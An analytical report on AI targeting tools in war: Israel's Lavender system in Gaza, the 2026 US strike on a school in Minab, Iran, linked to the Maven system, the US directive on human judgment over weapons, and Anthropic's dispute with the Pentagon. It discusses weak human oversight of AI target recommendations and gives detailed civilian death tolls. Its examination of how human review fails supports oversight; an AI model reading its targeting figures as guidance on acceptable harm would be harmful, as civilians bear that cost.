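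Officers told Abraham that Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. A camera can't settle such cases, and sometimes even a full investigation can't, because the answer depends on how "operative" is defined. One officer asked whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or who left it years ago, counts as an operative. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A program trained on such examples will mark similar people, and those marks will be correct by the definition it learned.

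### What the six officers said

Abraham's account relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and used these systems. Four said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people, most of them suspected junior militants. A senior officer, "B.", called this the peak and said the number changed all the time. Nobody has published how many of the marked people the military attacked.

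According to the officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the marked people by hand about two weeks into the war and found that Lavender was right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. If 10% of 37,000 marks were wrong, 3,700 people were wrongly marked, or about one in 600 of the Gaza residents not affiliated with Hamas.

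The sample of 300 cases was large enough that chance alone would shift the result by only three or four percentage points. The staff's definition of a correct result is a bigger problem, because affiliation with Hamas is broader than membership of its armed wing. The share of marked people who were not fighters may therefore have been well above 10%. The 10% figure also applies only to the threshold in use on the day of the check.

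B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He checked that the target was a man, often by listening to the voice, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. This check catches the mistake when a militant has given his phone to his wife, but not when his son or brother now carries it. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes involved a son or brother with the phone.

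Fifty 20-second checks take about 17 minutes. At ten minutes each, they would take a little over eight hours, about one long shift. Officers had other work, such as estimating civilian deaths, but the short checks seem to have reflected a decision about what was worth the time. Another officer defended that decision because he thought an investigation was justified for a senior commander but not for a junior militant, and he accepted that some attacks would hit the wrong person.

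The officers contradict each other on timing. One officer, "E.", said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save munitions. Another said the home-tracking list grew to tens of thousands of people a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. If E. is right, the bombing was ending just as the army began to accept Lavender's lists automatically.

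### The denial and the Washington Post's account

The Israeli military published a description of its systems, IDF (2024), and last updated it in October 2026. It denies reports that Gospel and Lavender choose targets autonomously and that their use breaks international law, calling these reports "completely false". It says Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to research, and Lavender is "a general-purpose database" that connects existing information about members of armed groups. According to the description, neither can be the sole basis for a target. An analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides on the strike after an individual assessment of the expected civilian harm. The description does not mention Where's Daddy.

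Most of this describes what the military's procedures require, whereas the officers described what they did in the first weeks of the war. Units can ignore even strict rules. The denial that the systems act autonomously also doesn't address the officers' main allegation, that people approved the targets without examining them. The military could answer that allegation by publishing how long analysts spent on each recommendation and how many they rejected, but it has released no such figures.

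The Washington Post investigation, based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people, supports part of each account. Vetting a recommendation took from three minutes to five hours. The shortest time is nine times as long as B.'s 20 seconds, and five hours is enough for a real investigation. But two people said that the army had reduced the human-source intelligence required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people with no confirmation at all. Another person said that at times the only check was whether the target was male, as B. had described. Because both investigations protect their sources' identities, they may share some sources.

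The Post also found that senior commanders were not told whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a person. Commanders who don't know this can't ask the right questions, however much time they have.

None of these accounts disputes that a person approved each strike, but whether that person had real control depended on the unit and the week. An analyst who spent five hours on a file could understand the attack and refuse it. B. could formally refuse, but he had almost no information to base a refusal on, and he said he added nothing except "a stamp of approval". His situation went beyond automation bias, because officers said they had to treat Lavender's output much like an order. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) argues more generally that people have wrongly come to treat human authorisation of an attack as a meaningful assessment of whether it is lawful.

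### Two numbers that commanders set

The first number was the score at which someone became a target. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold because superiors kept shouting for more. A lower threshold adds people who resemble the known militants less. Suppose a list has 20,000 names, 90% of them correct, and lowering the threshold adds 10,000 names, 60% of them correct. The list grows by half, but the number of people on it by mistake triples, from 2,000 to 6,000, without any change to the software.

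The second was the number of civilians whom officers could kill along with each target. Two officers told Abraham that in the first weeks the limit was 15 or 20 for a junior militant. On several occasions the army accepted more than 100 for a senior commander. A former legal adviser to the Israeli military told the Post that the accepted ratio in 2014 was one civilian for a high-level militant. According to a general who helped run the US campaign against Islamic State, US forces typically allowed no civilian deaths for a low-level commander, and a strike expected to kill 15 needed special permission.

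When the limit on civilian deaths per strike is high, even perfect identification of targets saves few lives. One officer gave the example of a militant at home with ten civilians. The table shows the results of 100 such strikes, assuming that a bomb kills everyone in the house.

| | Strikes | Militants killed | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of targets correctly identified, attacked at home | 100 | 90 | 1,010 |
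| All correctly identified, the ten wrong strikes cancelled | 90 | 90 | 900 |
| 90% correctly identified, attacked elsewhere with one bystander each | 100 | 90 | 110 |

Attacking the same people away from their families prevents 900 deaths even with every identification error left in, compared with 110 from removing all the errors. The officers said the army chose homes because they were the easiest place to find someone. Three of them said the army used only unguided bombs on junior militants, to save its expensive bombs.

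Applying a limit also requires counting the people inside. In one campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, according to a soldier who spoke to the Post, analysts divided the number of phones connecting to a nearby mast by the number of people who normally lived in the district. If the result was 25% or less, the system showed a green light and the building could go to a commander for a decision. The method missed children without phones and people whose batteries were flat. If 20 of a building's 40 residents were at home but only 10 of them had working phones, the method would count 10 people and wrongly place the building below a limit of 15.

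RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, blames the purpose the military gave these tools and the error rate it reportedly tolerated. Machine learning could in theory make an analyst's picture of a target much more accurate. B.'s testimony offers some support for the view that policy mattered more than software. Lavender stayed the same while the army cut the limit from 15 to five and then raised it again, but B. said the lower limit made attacks "really difficult", because officers could not bomb a house with the whole family home.

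Ben Daniel, who considers the war a genocide, argues that the intent to kill on this scale existed from the start but that Israel could not have carried it out without AI. Halevi's shortage of approved targets fits this argument. Netanyahu's reported reply, "I don't care about targets," fits it less well, because a government willing to bomb without targets did not strictly need software to find them. One officer said the army also toppled evacuated high-rises purely as a deterrent. The software made the most difference for tens of thousands of junior militants whom Israel had not tracked before the war. Because the limit on civilian deaths was high, the army could then consider bombing any of them in their family homes.

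B. also made a version of Arkin's argument about emotion, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. But he added that the machine's coldness "made it easier". His colleagues described a vengeful mood that shaped the limits themselves, so the people who chose the numbers the software used may have wanted revenge.

### Findings from 2025 and 2026

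No one has published a count of the deaths from strikes that these systems recommended. Across the whole war, Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 dead by February 2026, and Israeli military officials had reportedly accepted a figure of about 70,000 the month before. UN satellite analysis found about 78% of the territory's buildings damaged or destroyed by July 2025.

The share of civilians among the dead is harder to establish. *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a +972 investigation from August 2025 reposted by AURDIP, compares an internal army database with the Health Ministry's death count. In May 2025 the database listed about 8,900 named militants as dead or probably dead, and the ministry's total was 53,000. If everyone else killed was a civilian, civilians made up 83% of the dead.

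The Forward objects that the army never claimed those 8,900 were all the fighters it had killed. The investigation's sources agree that the true number is probably higher, since the database leaves out fighters the army could not identify by name and people who fought without being members. If the real number were twice as high, civilians would still make up about two thirds of the dead. Neither figure measures Lavender's accuracy, because a civilian killed beside a correctly identified militant is not an identification error.

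In June 2026 Rehak and the legal researcher Taylor Woodcock published a paper concluding that the use of Lavender systematically violates the law of war. Their account of the system draws on the earlier journalism, so it adds legal and technical analysis but doesn't independently confirm the 20-second or 10% figures. New testimony came in September with *NAZA*, a documentary named after the army's abbreviation for the civilians it expects a strike to kill. The directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), present it as proof, from the people responsible, that the killing of civilians was calculated and intentional. Abraham also wrote the 2024 investigation, so much of the detailed public evidence still comes through one journalist, and the Post's account is valuable mainly because it doesn't come through him.

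### Can a number stand in for proportionality?

Armies call the limit on expected civilian deaths from a strike a *non-combatant casualty cut-off value*. In US practice, a strike expected to exceed this limit needed approval from a higher level, but the limit did not define what was lawful. Dorsey's *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, published in the International Review of the Red Cross in January 2026, argues that such numbers nevertheless displace the judgment that proportionality requires.

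The law requires a separate judgment for each attack, by the standard of a reasonable commander. A strike on a crew about to fire rockets at a town offers a much greater military advantage than a strike on a junior member of an armed group asleep at home. If each strike is likely to kill ten civilians, a limit of 15 civilian deaths per strike allows both.

Dorsey thinks the number also acts as an anchor, pulling commanders' later estimates and judgments towards it. Commanders may start to treat any toll below it as acceptable and stop looking for ways to reduce civilian harm, although the law requires them to take precautions before they weigh the remaining harm. When high tolls become routine, the level that seems normal can rise in the next round of planning. Decision-support software strengthens these effects because it produces many casualty estimates quickly and makes them look precise.

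There is a good defence of numerical cut-offs, based partly on their original purpose. Without a number, the rule leaves commanders a wide margin, and an angry or hurried officer can persuade himself that almost any toll is justified. With a low limit, he has to stop and ask someone else. If the limit is zero, every strike expected to kill a civilian must be referred to a higher level. The cut to five in Gaza apparently restrained officers who had felt little restraint before. Numbers also leave a record, so critics can compare limits of 15 or 20 with the American limit of zero, which they could not do with an unwritten sense of what is reasonable.

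The limit's effect depends on what officers do below it. If they still weigh each attack and look for a way to spare the family, the limit adds a second check, but if they treat it as permission, it replaces that judgment. An officer, "A.", told Abraham that anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two could be bombed along with 20 civilians without special permission, and that "the principle of proportionality did not exist" in practice. The military says its procedures forbid strikes on whole categories of people and require a separate assessment for each strike.

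Commanders who assess each strike carefully can still overlook the total number of civilians killed. If the limit is 15 expected civilian deaths per attack, a thousand attacks expected to kill 14 civilians each would be expected to kill 14,000 in total, without any attack going to a higher level for review. An army could set a second limit on the running total, so that a senior commander has to reconsider the campaign after, say, every 100 expected civilian deaths.

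Either limit is only as reliable as the estimates it depends on. Dorsey wants armies to count the same kinds of harm before and after each attack, and to correct their methods when their predictions are too low. For the buildings in northern Gaza, this would mean comparing the phone counts with the number of bodies that rescuers later found.

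## The strike on the Minab school in 2026

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, US cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had been a school for about ten years, satellite pictures showed its sports field, and at least one US analyst had identified it as a school. Identifying the building was much easier than determining whether a man in Gaza belonged to an armed group, which could be hard even with a full investigation.

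Satellite pictures, video, witnesses and a United Nations inquiry provide good evidence of what happened at the school. Public accounts of what happened inside the US military beforehand come mainly from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon had not published its own findings by October 23, 2026.

### The morning of the strike

The fullest account of the strike is The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), an Associated Press investigation. The school, Shajareh Tayyebeh, was one of more than 30 of that name for children from families close to the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's paramilitary force, or to other state institutions. The Guard had a naval base next door. Some pupils were children of its officers, and others came from local families. Boys and girls both studied there, in separate rooms, though press reports often call it a girls'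 school.

February 28 was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. When staff heard that bombs had begun to fall on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., they phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that all schools in the country would close. One father fetched his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two relatives, aged six and seven, who said their own father was on his way. He heard the explosions ten minutes after he left.

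The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran puts the strike between 10:30 and 11:30. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) quotes its report. The investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. They found that the school was hit twice, first on the lower floor and then, shortly after, on the upper floor, where children had moved. Weapons specialists identified the munition as a Tomahawk, a US cruise missile that Iran does not have. The AP could not confirm how many munitions hit the school itself.

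The mission ruled out a stray missile and damage from a strike on the base. It concluded that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact". Someone had therefore chosen this building as a target, though the finding doesn't mean that they intended to attack a school. They presumably believed it was something else.

In a statement to the Human Rights Council, published as UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026), the mission's chair, Sara Hossain, said the investigators had no access to the country and had captured only part of the violations. They interviewed 73 witnesses, but their report also covers the Iranian government's killing of protesters, so fewer than 73 must have known about Minab.

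### How many people died

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the UN mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Other accounts of the same UN report give less exact figures: "at least 156" dead in YAC News, and more than 150, about 120 of them children, in Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), a UN News text.

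The Iranian figures changed over time. Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) records the official total of 168 and a March 3 breakdown from the judiciary's news agency. A CNN report carried by Egypt Independent cites a higher number from state media.

| Source | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| UN mission, according to EconoTimes | 157 | 123 |
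| Airwars, victims identified by name | 157 | 123 |
| Iranian authorities, early March | 168 | At least 110 |
| Iranian state media, according to CNN | 182 | 168 |

The last row is probably a mix-up, since 168 is Iran's usual figure for all deaths. The March 3 breakdown doesn't add up either. It lists 66 boys and 54 girls (120 children), 26 teachers and four parents, for a total of 150.

The monitoring group Airwars spent months identifying victims by name from public sources. It identified 123 children, all 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 staff. Airwars thinks the true toll is between 157 and 168. The lower figure is the safest minimum because it is based on named victims.

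### How a school stayed on a target list

The school building had once belonged to the base. The New York Times (2026) reviewed satellite images and found that a fence had separated the school from the base by 2016 at the latest. The images also show that watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, and someone painted a sports field on the asphalt and coloured the walls blue and pink.

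The military did not update its record when the building changed. People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, still labeled the building as military when it passed the data to US Central Command, the headquarters running the war. A separate anonymous source in WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* also said that Central Command had used coordinates based on outdated DIA data. The DIA did not respond to a request for comment.

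An anonymous US official told the AP that one analyst appears to have identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that this was not shared widely enough among intelligence and military staffs. The people who developed the targets did not know about it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found two central failures: staff missed the analyst's note, and the systems were not connected.

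Senator Tim Kaine's office (2026) published a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that dates the analyst's concerns to 2019 and criticizes the school's inclusion on "lists of verified targets". The letter is official, but its information about the analyst comes from press reports, so it does not independently confirm them.

The best description of the next step is of normal practice. Former military officials told the news site Semafor, for the article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), that the base would have been a "deliberate target", meaning one that staff select well in advance. It probably came from a list that the US has built over decades and that military lawyers examine. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike.

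The lawyers' review offers limited protection against misidentified targets. Lawyers judge whether attacking the target as described is lawful, and attacking a naval base in wartime usually is. If the description is wrong, even careful legal advice can lead to an attack on a school.

The UN mission found that the US had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it, according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. These officials did not mention that intelligence. It is compatible with the outdated record, since staff would more readily believe a commander was there if they thought the building belonged to the Guard. But it would mean that staff had handled newer information about the site and still had not checked what the building was.

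No public account names the person who approved the strike. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said on October 23 that he believed AI had helped with the targeting and that a person had made the final decision. EconoTimes reported this as his own assessment, and he did not claim to have seen the investigation.

### Two accounts of what the software did

In March, Albergotti's sources rejected the idea that AI was to blame. In September, Bloomberg reported that people involved in the Pentagon's internal review said the Maven Smart System had played a larger part, according to EconoTimes's summary of the investigation.

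| | Albergotti's sources, March | Bloomberg's sources, September |
|---|---|---|
| Who they were (all anonymous) | Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign | People involved in the internal review |
| Where the error began | Analysts missed changes in satellite pictures and public information about the school, or did not add it to the database | Military records still labelled the site as a Guard facility |
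| What the software did | Little, because AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets | Maven included the site among its recommendations for the first day |
| What people did | Built the target list and reviewed it | Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much |

The accounts agree that the error began with people and old data, but they disagree about whether Maven handled this target. Bloomberg's sources were better placed to know, because they spoke later and knew what the review had found. Albergotti wrote less than three weeks after the strike, and much of the article describes what reviewers would normally have done. Klare also cites senior US officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in the campaign, which is inconsistent with Maven being used only for moving targets.

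Both groups have a stake in who is blamed. An officer who approved a list of targets has a reason to blame the software, and anyone who promoted the software has a reason to blame the analysts.

If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven took an entry that already listed the school building as military and proposed the building as a target. In that case, the software did not itself misidentify the school, as an image detector does when it mistakes a lorry for a launcher, and it may have worked as designed.

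Maven could still have made the error more dangerous. A recommendation produced in February 2026 looks like a new judgment even when it relies on a label that is ten years old. An officer who sees the site near the top of a list may assume that several sources support it, although they all draw on one entry. The sources also told Bloomberg that Maven cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. People had spent some of those hours reading files, and a person reading a file may notice how old it is.

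Staff without Maven might well have attacked the school too, since human reviewers had missed the wrong entry for about a decade. To show that the strike would not have happened without the software, an investigator would need to know whether planners working by hand would have put this building on the first day's list, and whether they would have looked at a new picture first. The Pentagon's files may contain the answer to the first question, since planners had presumably prepared earlier lists for a war with Iran.

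Albergotti argues the opposite, that AI would probably have avoided this error because it can take in much more information than human analysts. Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings, and an internet search might have been enough to find it. A language model with access to those sources could have run that search for every target on the list. But Maven already included Claude, and the school stayed on the list. There is no public record of which sources the military had connected to the model or what staff asked it to do, and both affected what it could have found.

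### The staff who used to check for civilians

In late 2022, Congress directed the Pentagon to create the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office meant to prevent accidents of this kind. Its work included updating the no-strike lists. Wes Bryant, who joined the office in 2024 as its branch chief for assessing civilian harm, told the AP that this work stopped when Hegseth cut the office. The office reportedly lost about 90% of its staff.

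While target developers try to establish what the enemy uses a building for, a civilian-protection team checks who else is there. It looks for schools, clinics and homes even where the file mentions only soldiers. Bloomberg's sources said that no civilian-harm specialist assessed the Minab site before the strike, and Bloomberg linked this to the staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role.

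An anonymous former Pentagon official went further and told the AP that the bombing was a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. In March, more than 45 senators wrote in a letter that the cuts had "robbed military commands of crucial resources" for preventing civilian harm, as the Daily Herald quotes from an AP report.

The dates make the stronger claim doubtful. The building was a school by 2016, the analyst flagged it around 2019, and the office did not exist until late 2022. Bryant himself said that people in the Pentagon knew the no-strike list was out of date while he worked there. The cuts therefore did not create the false entry, and the office had not corrected it when it was fully staffed.

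They did reduce the chance that someone would correct it before the war. Suppose a team can recheck a fifth of all old entries each year, chosen at random. The chance that a particular entry goes unchecked for three years is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so the team has about an even chance of reaching it. If planners gave the team the target list for the first day of a war and asked it to start there, the chance of reaching an entry on that list would be much higher. Without the team, a correction depends on someone else taking an interest in the entry.

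### Mistake or war crime

According to Lawfare, the law requires attackers to be diligent in verifying a target, but not to make every possible check. An honest error after proper checks is therefore not a crime, even if many people die.

The UN mission decided that the US had not met this standard. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike was a war crime, which is a lower threshold than a conviction requires. The school was clearly identifiable, and the mission found no evidence of military use. In its view, the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target was more than negligence, because the US was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and attacked recklessly.

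News reports differ on which crime the mission meant. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article for Antiwar.com, quotes the mission's finding as "launching an indiscriminate attack", and the Reuters report gives the same offence. EconoTimes quotes "making a civilian object the object of an attack". The first version has more support. The mission reached the same conclusion about a strike that day on a sports centre in Lamerd. Central Command said in March that it had launched no strikes there.

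Whether the finding of recklessness holds depends on what people knew. The AP's anonymous official said that the target developers did not know the building was a school, which supports a defence of honest error. But planners could have been aware of the risk without knowing that. If they knew that many entries were years old and that the no-strike list was out of date, they knew that some targets were likely to be wrong, and they could have checked them. The mission had no power to question the planners, but the Pentagon did, so the Pentagon's findings also matter to the legal question.

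US officials have said in general that their operations follow the law of armed conflict. The US mission in Geneva did not immediately respond to Reuters about the UN findings.

### The unpublished investigation

An anonymous official told the AP that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been struck. Most of what is known about the military's progress since then comes from leaks, and the rest comes from a few on-the-record statements.

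- **March 11.** An anonymous official said that a preliminary assessment had found the US at fault and that a formal investigation had begun, as OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported.
- **April.** The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command, an official later told CNN. The official explained the delay after that by the need to look further, because the failures went back years.
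- **May 19.** The head of Central Command said publicly that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).
- **Late June.** Hegseth said the Pentagon would release the report "when the appropriate time is right". President Donald Trump, who had first blamed Iran and then promised to accept the findings, said he had not read them and added, "I don't think it was us."
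- **July 13.** Members of Congress demanded the findings, as Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported for Reuters.
- **October 15.** Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold the report back until after the November midterm elections.

Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth on October 13 for a release date by October 26. As of October 23, the Pentagon had not announced one. After the 2021 Kabul strike, it accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

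The official's explanation for the delay is plausible, since tracing how several agencies handled an entry over a decade takes longer than reviewing eight hours of drone video. But it does not explain why the Pentagon could not confirm in the meantime that its missiles hit the school. Other commands also could not learn from the error while the findings stayed secret, and target lists for other countries may contain entries just as old.

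### What could have prevented it

Better image recognition alone would probably have changed little, because the label that put this building on the list came from a database, not from a detector misclassifying it as a barracks. Software trained to recognise schools might have picked out the sports field and the separate entrances, but only if someone had run it on buildings that the military already considered identified.

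Comparing old and new satellite pictures is much better suited to this error. According to Albergotti, the military has software that does this pixel by pixel, and reviewers can ask for it when they notice an anomaly. It is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. But a reviewer who has only outdated information and a current picture sees nothing suspicious, and so has no reason to request the comparison.

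The military could instead run the comparison on every target automatically. CNA's analysts proposed something similar in 2022 to detect changes between the casualty estimate and the strike. This would produce many false alarms, because most changes at a base are new sheds or parked vehicles. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets includes five buildings that have become civilian, and the software flags all five along with a tenth of the rest. At half an hour each, analysts would need about 53 hours to examine the roughly 105 flags, so two people could finish in a week.

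Linking the databases would have addressed the failure most directly, because an analyst had already written a note that contradicted the target entry. If both had been in the same system, the software could have matched them by location. Someone would still have to act on the match, and a note marked "for information" may go unread among thousands of entries. The system would therefore need to block a target until a named person had resolved the contradiction.

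More time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to look at new evidence. The building was visibly a school for about ten years before the strike, and no review in that period corrected the false entry. Half an hour per target is enough to check a recent image, a map and the internet. At that rate, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or under seven working days for ten people. A country that chooses when to start a war can do these checks beforehand, but keeping up would be harder once the war has begun and the software is producing new target lists every day.

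Additional reviewers would have had the same limitation, because they would all have read the same false label. A civilian-protection specialist would have been more useful than another targeting officer, because the specialist would have consulted different sources.

Most of these measures need little or no AI, though software could reduce the work they take. The simplest would be an expiry date, so that an entry drops off the target list unless someone confirms it with recent evidence. With a two-year limit, the Minab building would have been due for a new check at least four times between 2016 and the strike.

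## The US rule on human judgment and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The main US rule on human control of weapons, Directive 3000.09, would probably not have kept the Minab school off the target list. It mainly covers weapons that choose their own targets, and the missiles that hit the school were presumably aimed at a location people had approved. In 2026 the rule became part of a wider argument about who should set limits on military AI. Anthropic, the US company that makes the language model Claude, refused to supply it to the Pentagon without restrictions, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk.

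### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The Pentagon first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

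The US rule does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander can exercise judgment earlier, by deciding where to release the weapon, how long it will operate and what it may attack. The Pentagon may build and use autonomous weapons if senior officials agree.

The text does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving the phrase as ambiguous as it had been in 2012. A flexible word has some merit, because a ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile cannot deliberate the way a staff planning to bomb a house can. But without a definition, an inspector would have no standard for showing that a commander had used too little judgment.

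Other requirements are more concrete. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs. Developers must also reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

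### Which weapons need senior approval

Most autonomous weapons need approval before formal development and again before the military fields them. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree each time. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Does it need senior approval? |
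|---|---|---|
| Drone that homes in on a tank an operator has picked | Yes, as a semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| Drone that attacks any tank of a certain model in an area | Yes, as an autonomous weapon | Yes |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against missiles | Yes, as an autonomous weapon | No |
| Landmine | No | No |
| Separate software that recommends targets | Apparently not | No |

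The first two drones could be the same machine with different orders. A drone still counts as semi-autonomous if an operator chooses a particular formation of tanks and the drone picks one of them. A drone ordered to target any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because that order is not specific enough.

The exemption for defensive guns covers only systems that an operator supervises and that fire at objects such as missiles. A gun that automatically shot at people approaching a base would need approval. In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review.

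The rule is also limited to the Defense Department. It does not bind the CIA, which has played an active part in US drone strikes abroad, as the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* notes.

### Why targeting software falls outside

The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so software like Maven seems to fall outside it, although the definition of "weapon system" comes from another Pentagon document and a lawyer might dispute this reading. The directive does apply if developers build the same software into a weapon. But as long as an operator keeps control over the choice of targets, the weapon is only semi-autonomous and does not need the senior review.

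The Pentagon's general AI principles cover recommendation software. They call for testing and for a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but they do not require three senior officials to review the software before anyone uses it in a war.

Under the directive, machines that fire by themselves therefore get the closest scrutiny, but much of the recorded harm involves software whose recommendations a person approved. The officer in Gaza who spent 20 seconds on each name would, at least formally, have met the directive's definition of an operator selecting a target.

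CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole software-run "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to hitting it, as a weapon system. That would bring Maven under the rule, but it raises the question of where the chain begins. A translation program that mistranslates "payment" as part of a grenade launcher can put someone on a target list, yet few people would call the program a weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours updating the existing categories instead.

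### What has changed since 2023

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says the department's AI memo that month appeared to remove the requirement for human judgment. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, an article for the Arms Control Association, concludes only that the order implied the department would reassess earlier restraints. Liang still described the requirement as part of the directive that summer, so it had probably survived.

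In a June 5 national security memorandum, NSPM-11, President Donald Trump then ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hurried revision. He asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the new text shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026).

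The 90 days ended on September 3. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so it is unclear whether the 2023 text still fully describes its policy. An expert quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026) warned that the executive branch can have such directives "reinterpreted, waived or quietly revised" without asking Congress.

### How the dispute unfolded

Claude was already part of Maven, and Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's proposed contract changes, which removed these safeguards.

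On February 27, 2026, Hegseth directed that Anthropic be designated a "supply chain risk". US procurement law uses this term for the danger that an adversary could sabotage a system or spy through it. The Pentagon had never applied it to a US company, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. Anthropic sued. The designation also threatened the company's sales outside the military, because other firms with government business began to reconsider their contracts with it.

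The war against Iran began the next day, and the Pentagon kept using Claude during a six-month phase-out. So it was relying in combat on software from a supplier it had just labelled a risk. That is awkward for the government's case but doesn't refute it, because removing software from a headquarters in the first week of a war could be more dangerous than keeping it.

Both sides spoke of autonomous weapons, but Anthropic's condition was narrower than many accounts suggest. Human Rights Watch describes the company's red line as systems that would select and engage targets with no human involvement. That does not include ranking targets for a commander. Claude could still have done its reported work in Iran if the Pentagon had accepted both of Anthropic's conditions.

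### Are the models too unreliable?

Supporters of the restriction argue that current models make too many unpredictable mistakes to be allowed to kill without a human check. ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a coalition letter to the armed services committees, calls these weaknesses unacceptable risks in decisions to take a life.

Test results partly support this argument. The experimental Air Force program whose confidence rating far exceeded its accuracy would have been much more dangerous if it had been connected directly to a weapon. Even imperfect human review can help, since reviewers who catch seven in ten errors, as the West Point cadets may have done, would stop most of the mistaken attacks that an autonomous weapon would carry out.

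The Pentagon can answer that its directive already requires realistic tests, so a model that fails them should never reach a battlefield. The strength of that answer depends on the testers, and Liang reports that the Pentagon proposed in its 2026 budget request to cut funding for its operational test office by two thirds.

The objection that models are unreliable also weakens as they improve. At some point, a model may recognise a tank more dependably than a tired gunner does. A supplier that objects only to current models needs to say what test result would change its mind and who would run the test. Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object however well the machine performed, because they think a person should be accountable for each killing.

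### Should a supplier set the limits?

The government's best argument is that authority over the armed forces should rest with the president and the members of Congress who fund them, because voters can remove those officials but not the head of an AI company. If each supplier wrote its own rules of war, what a unit could lawfully do might depend on whose software it had bought. A commander also needs to know that a program will keep working during an operation its maker dislikes.

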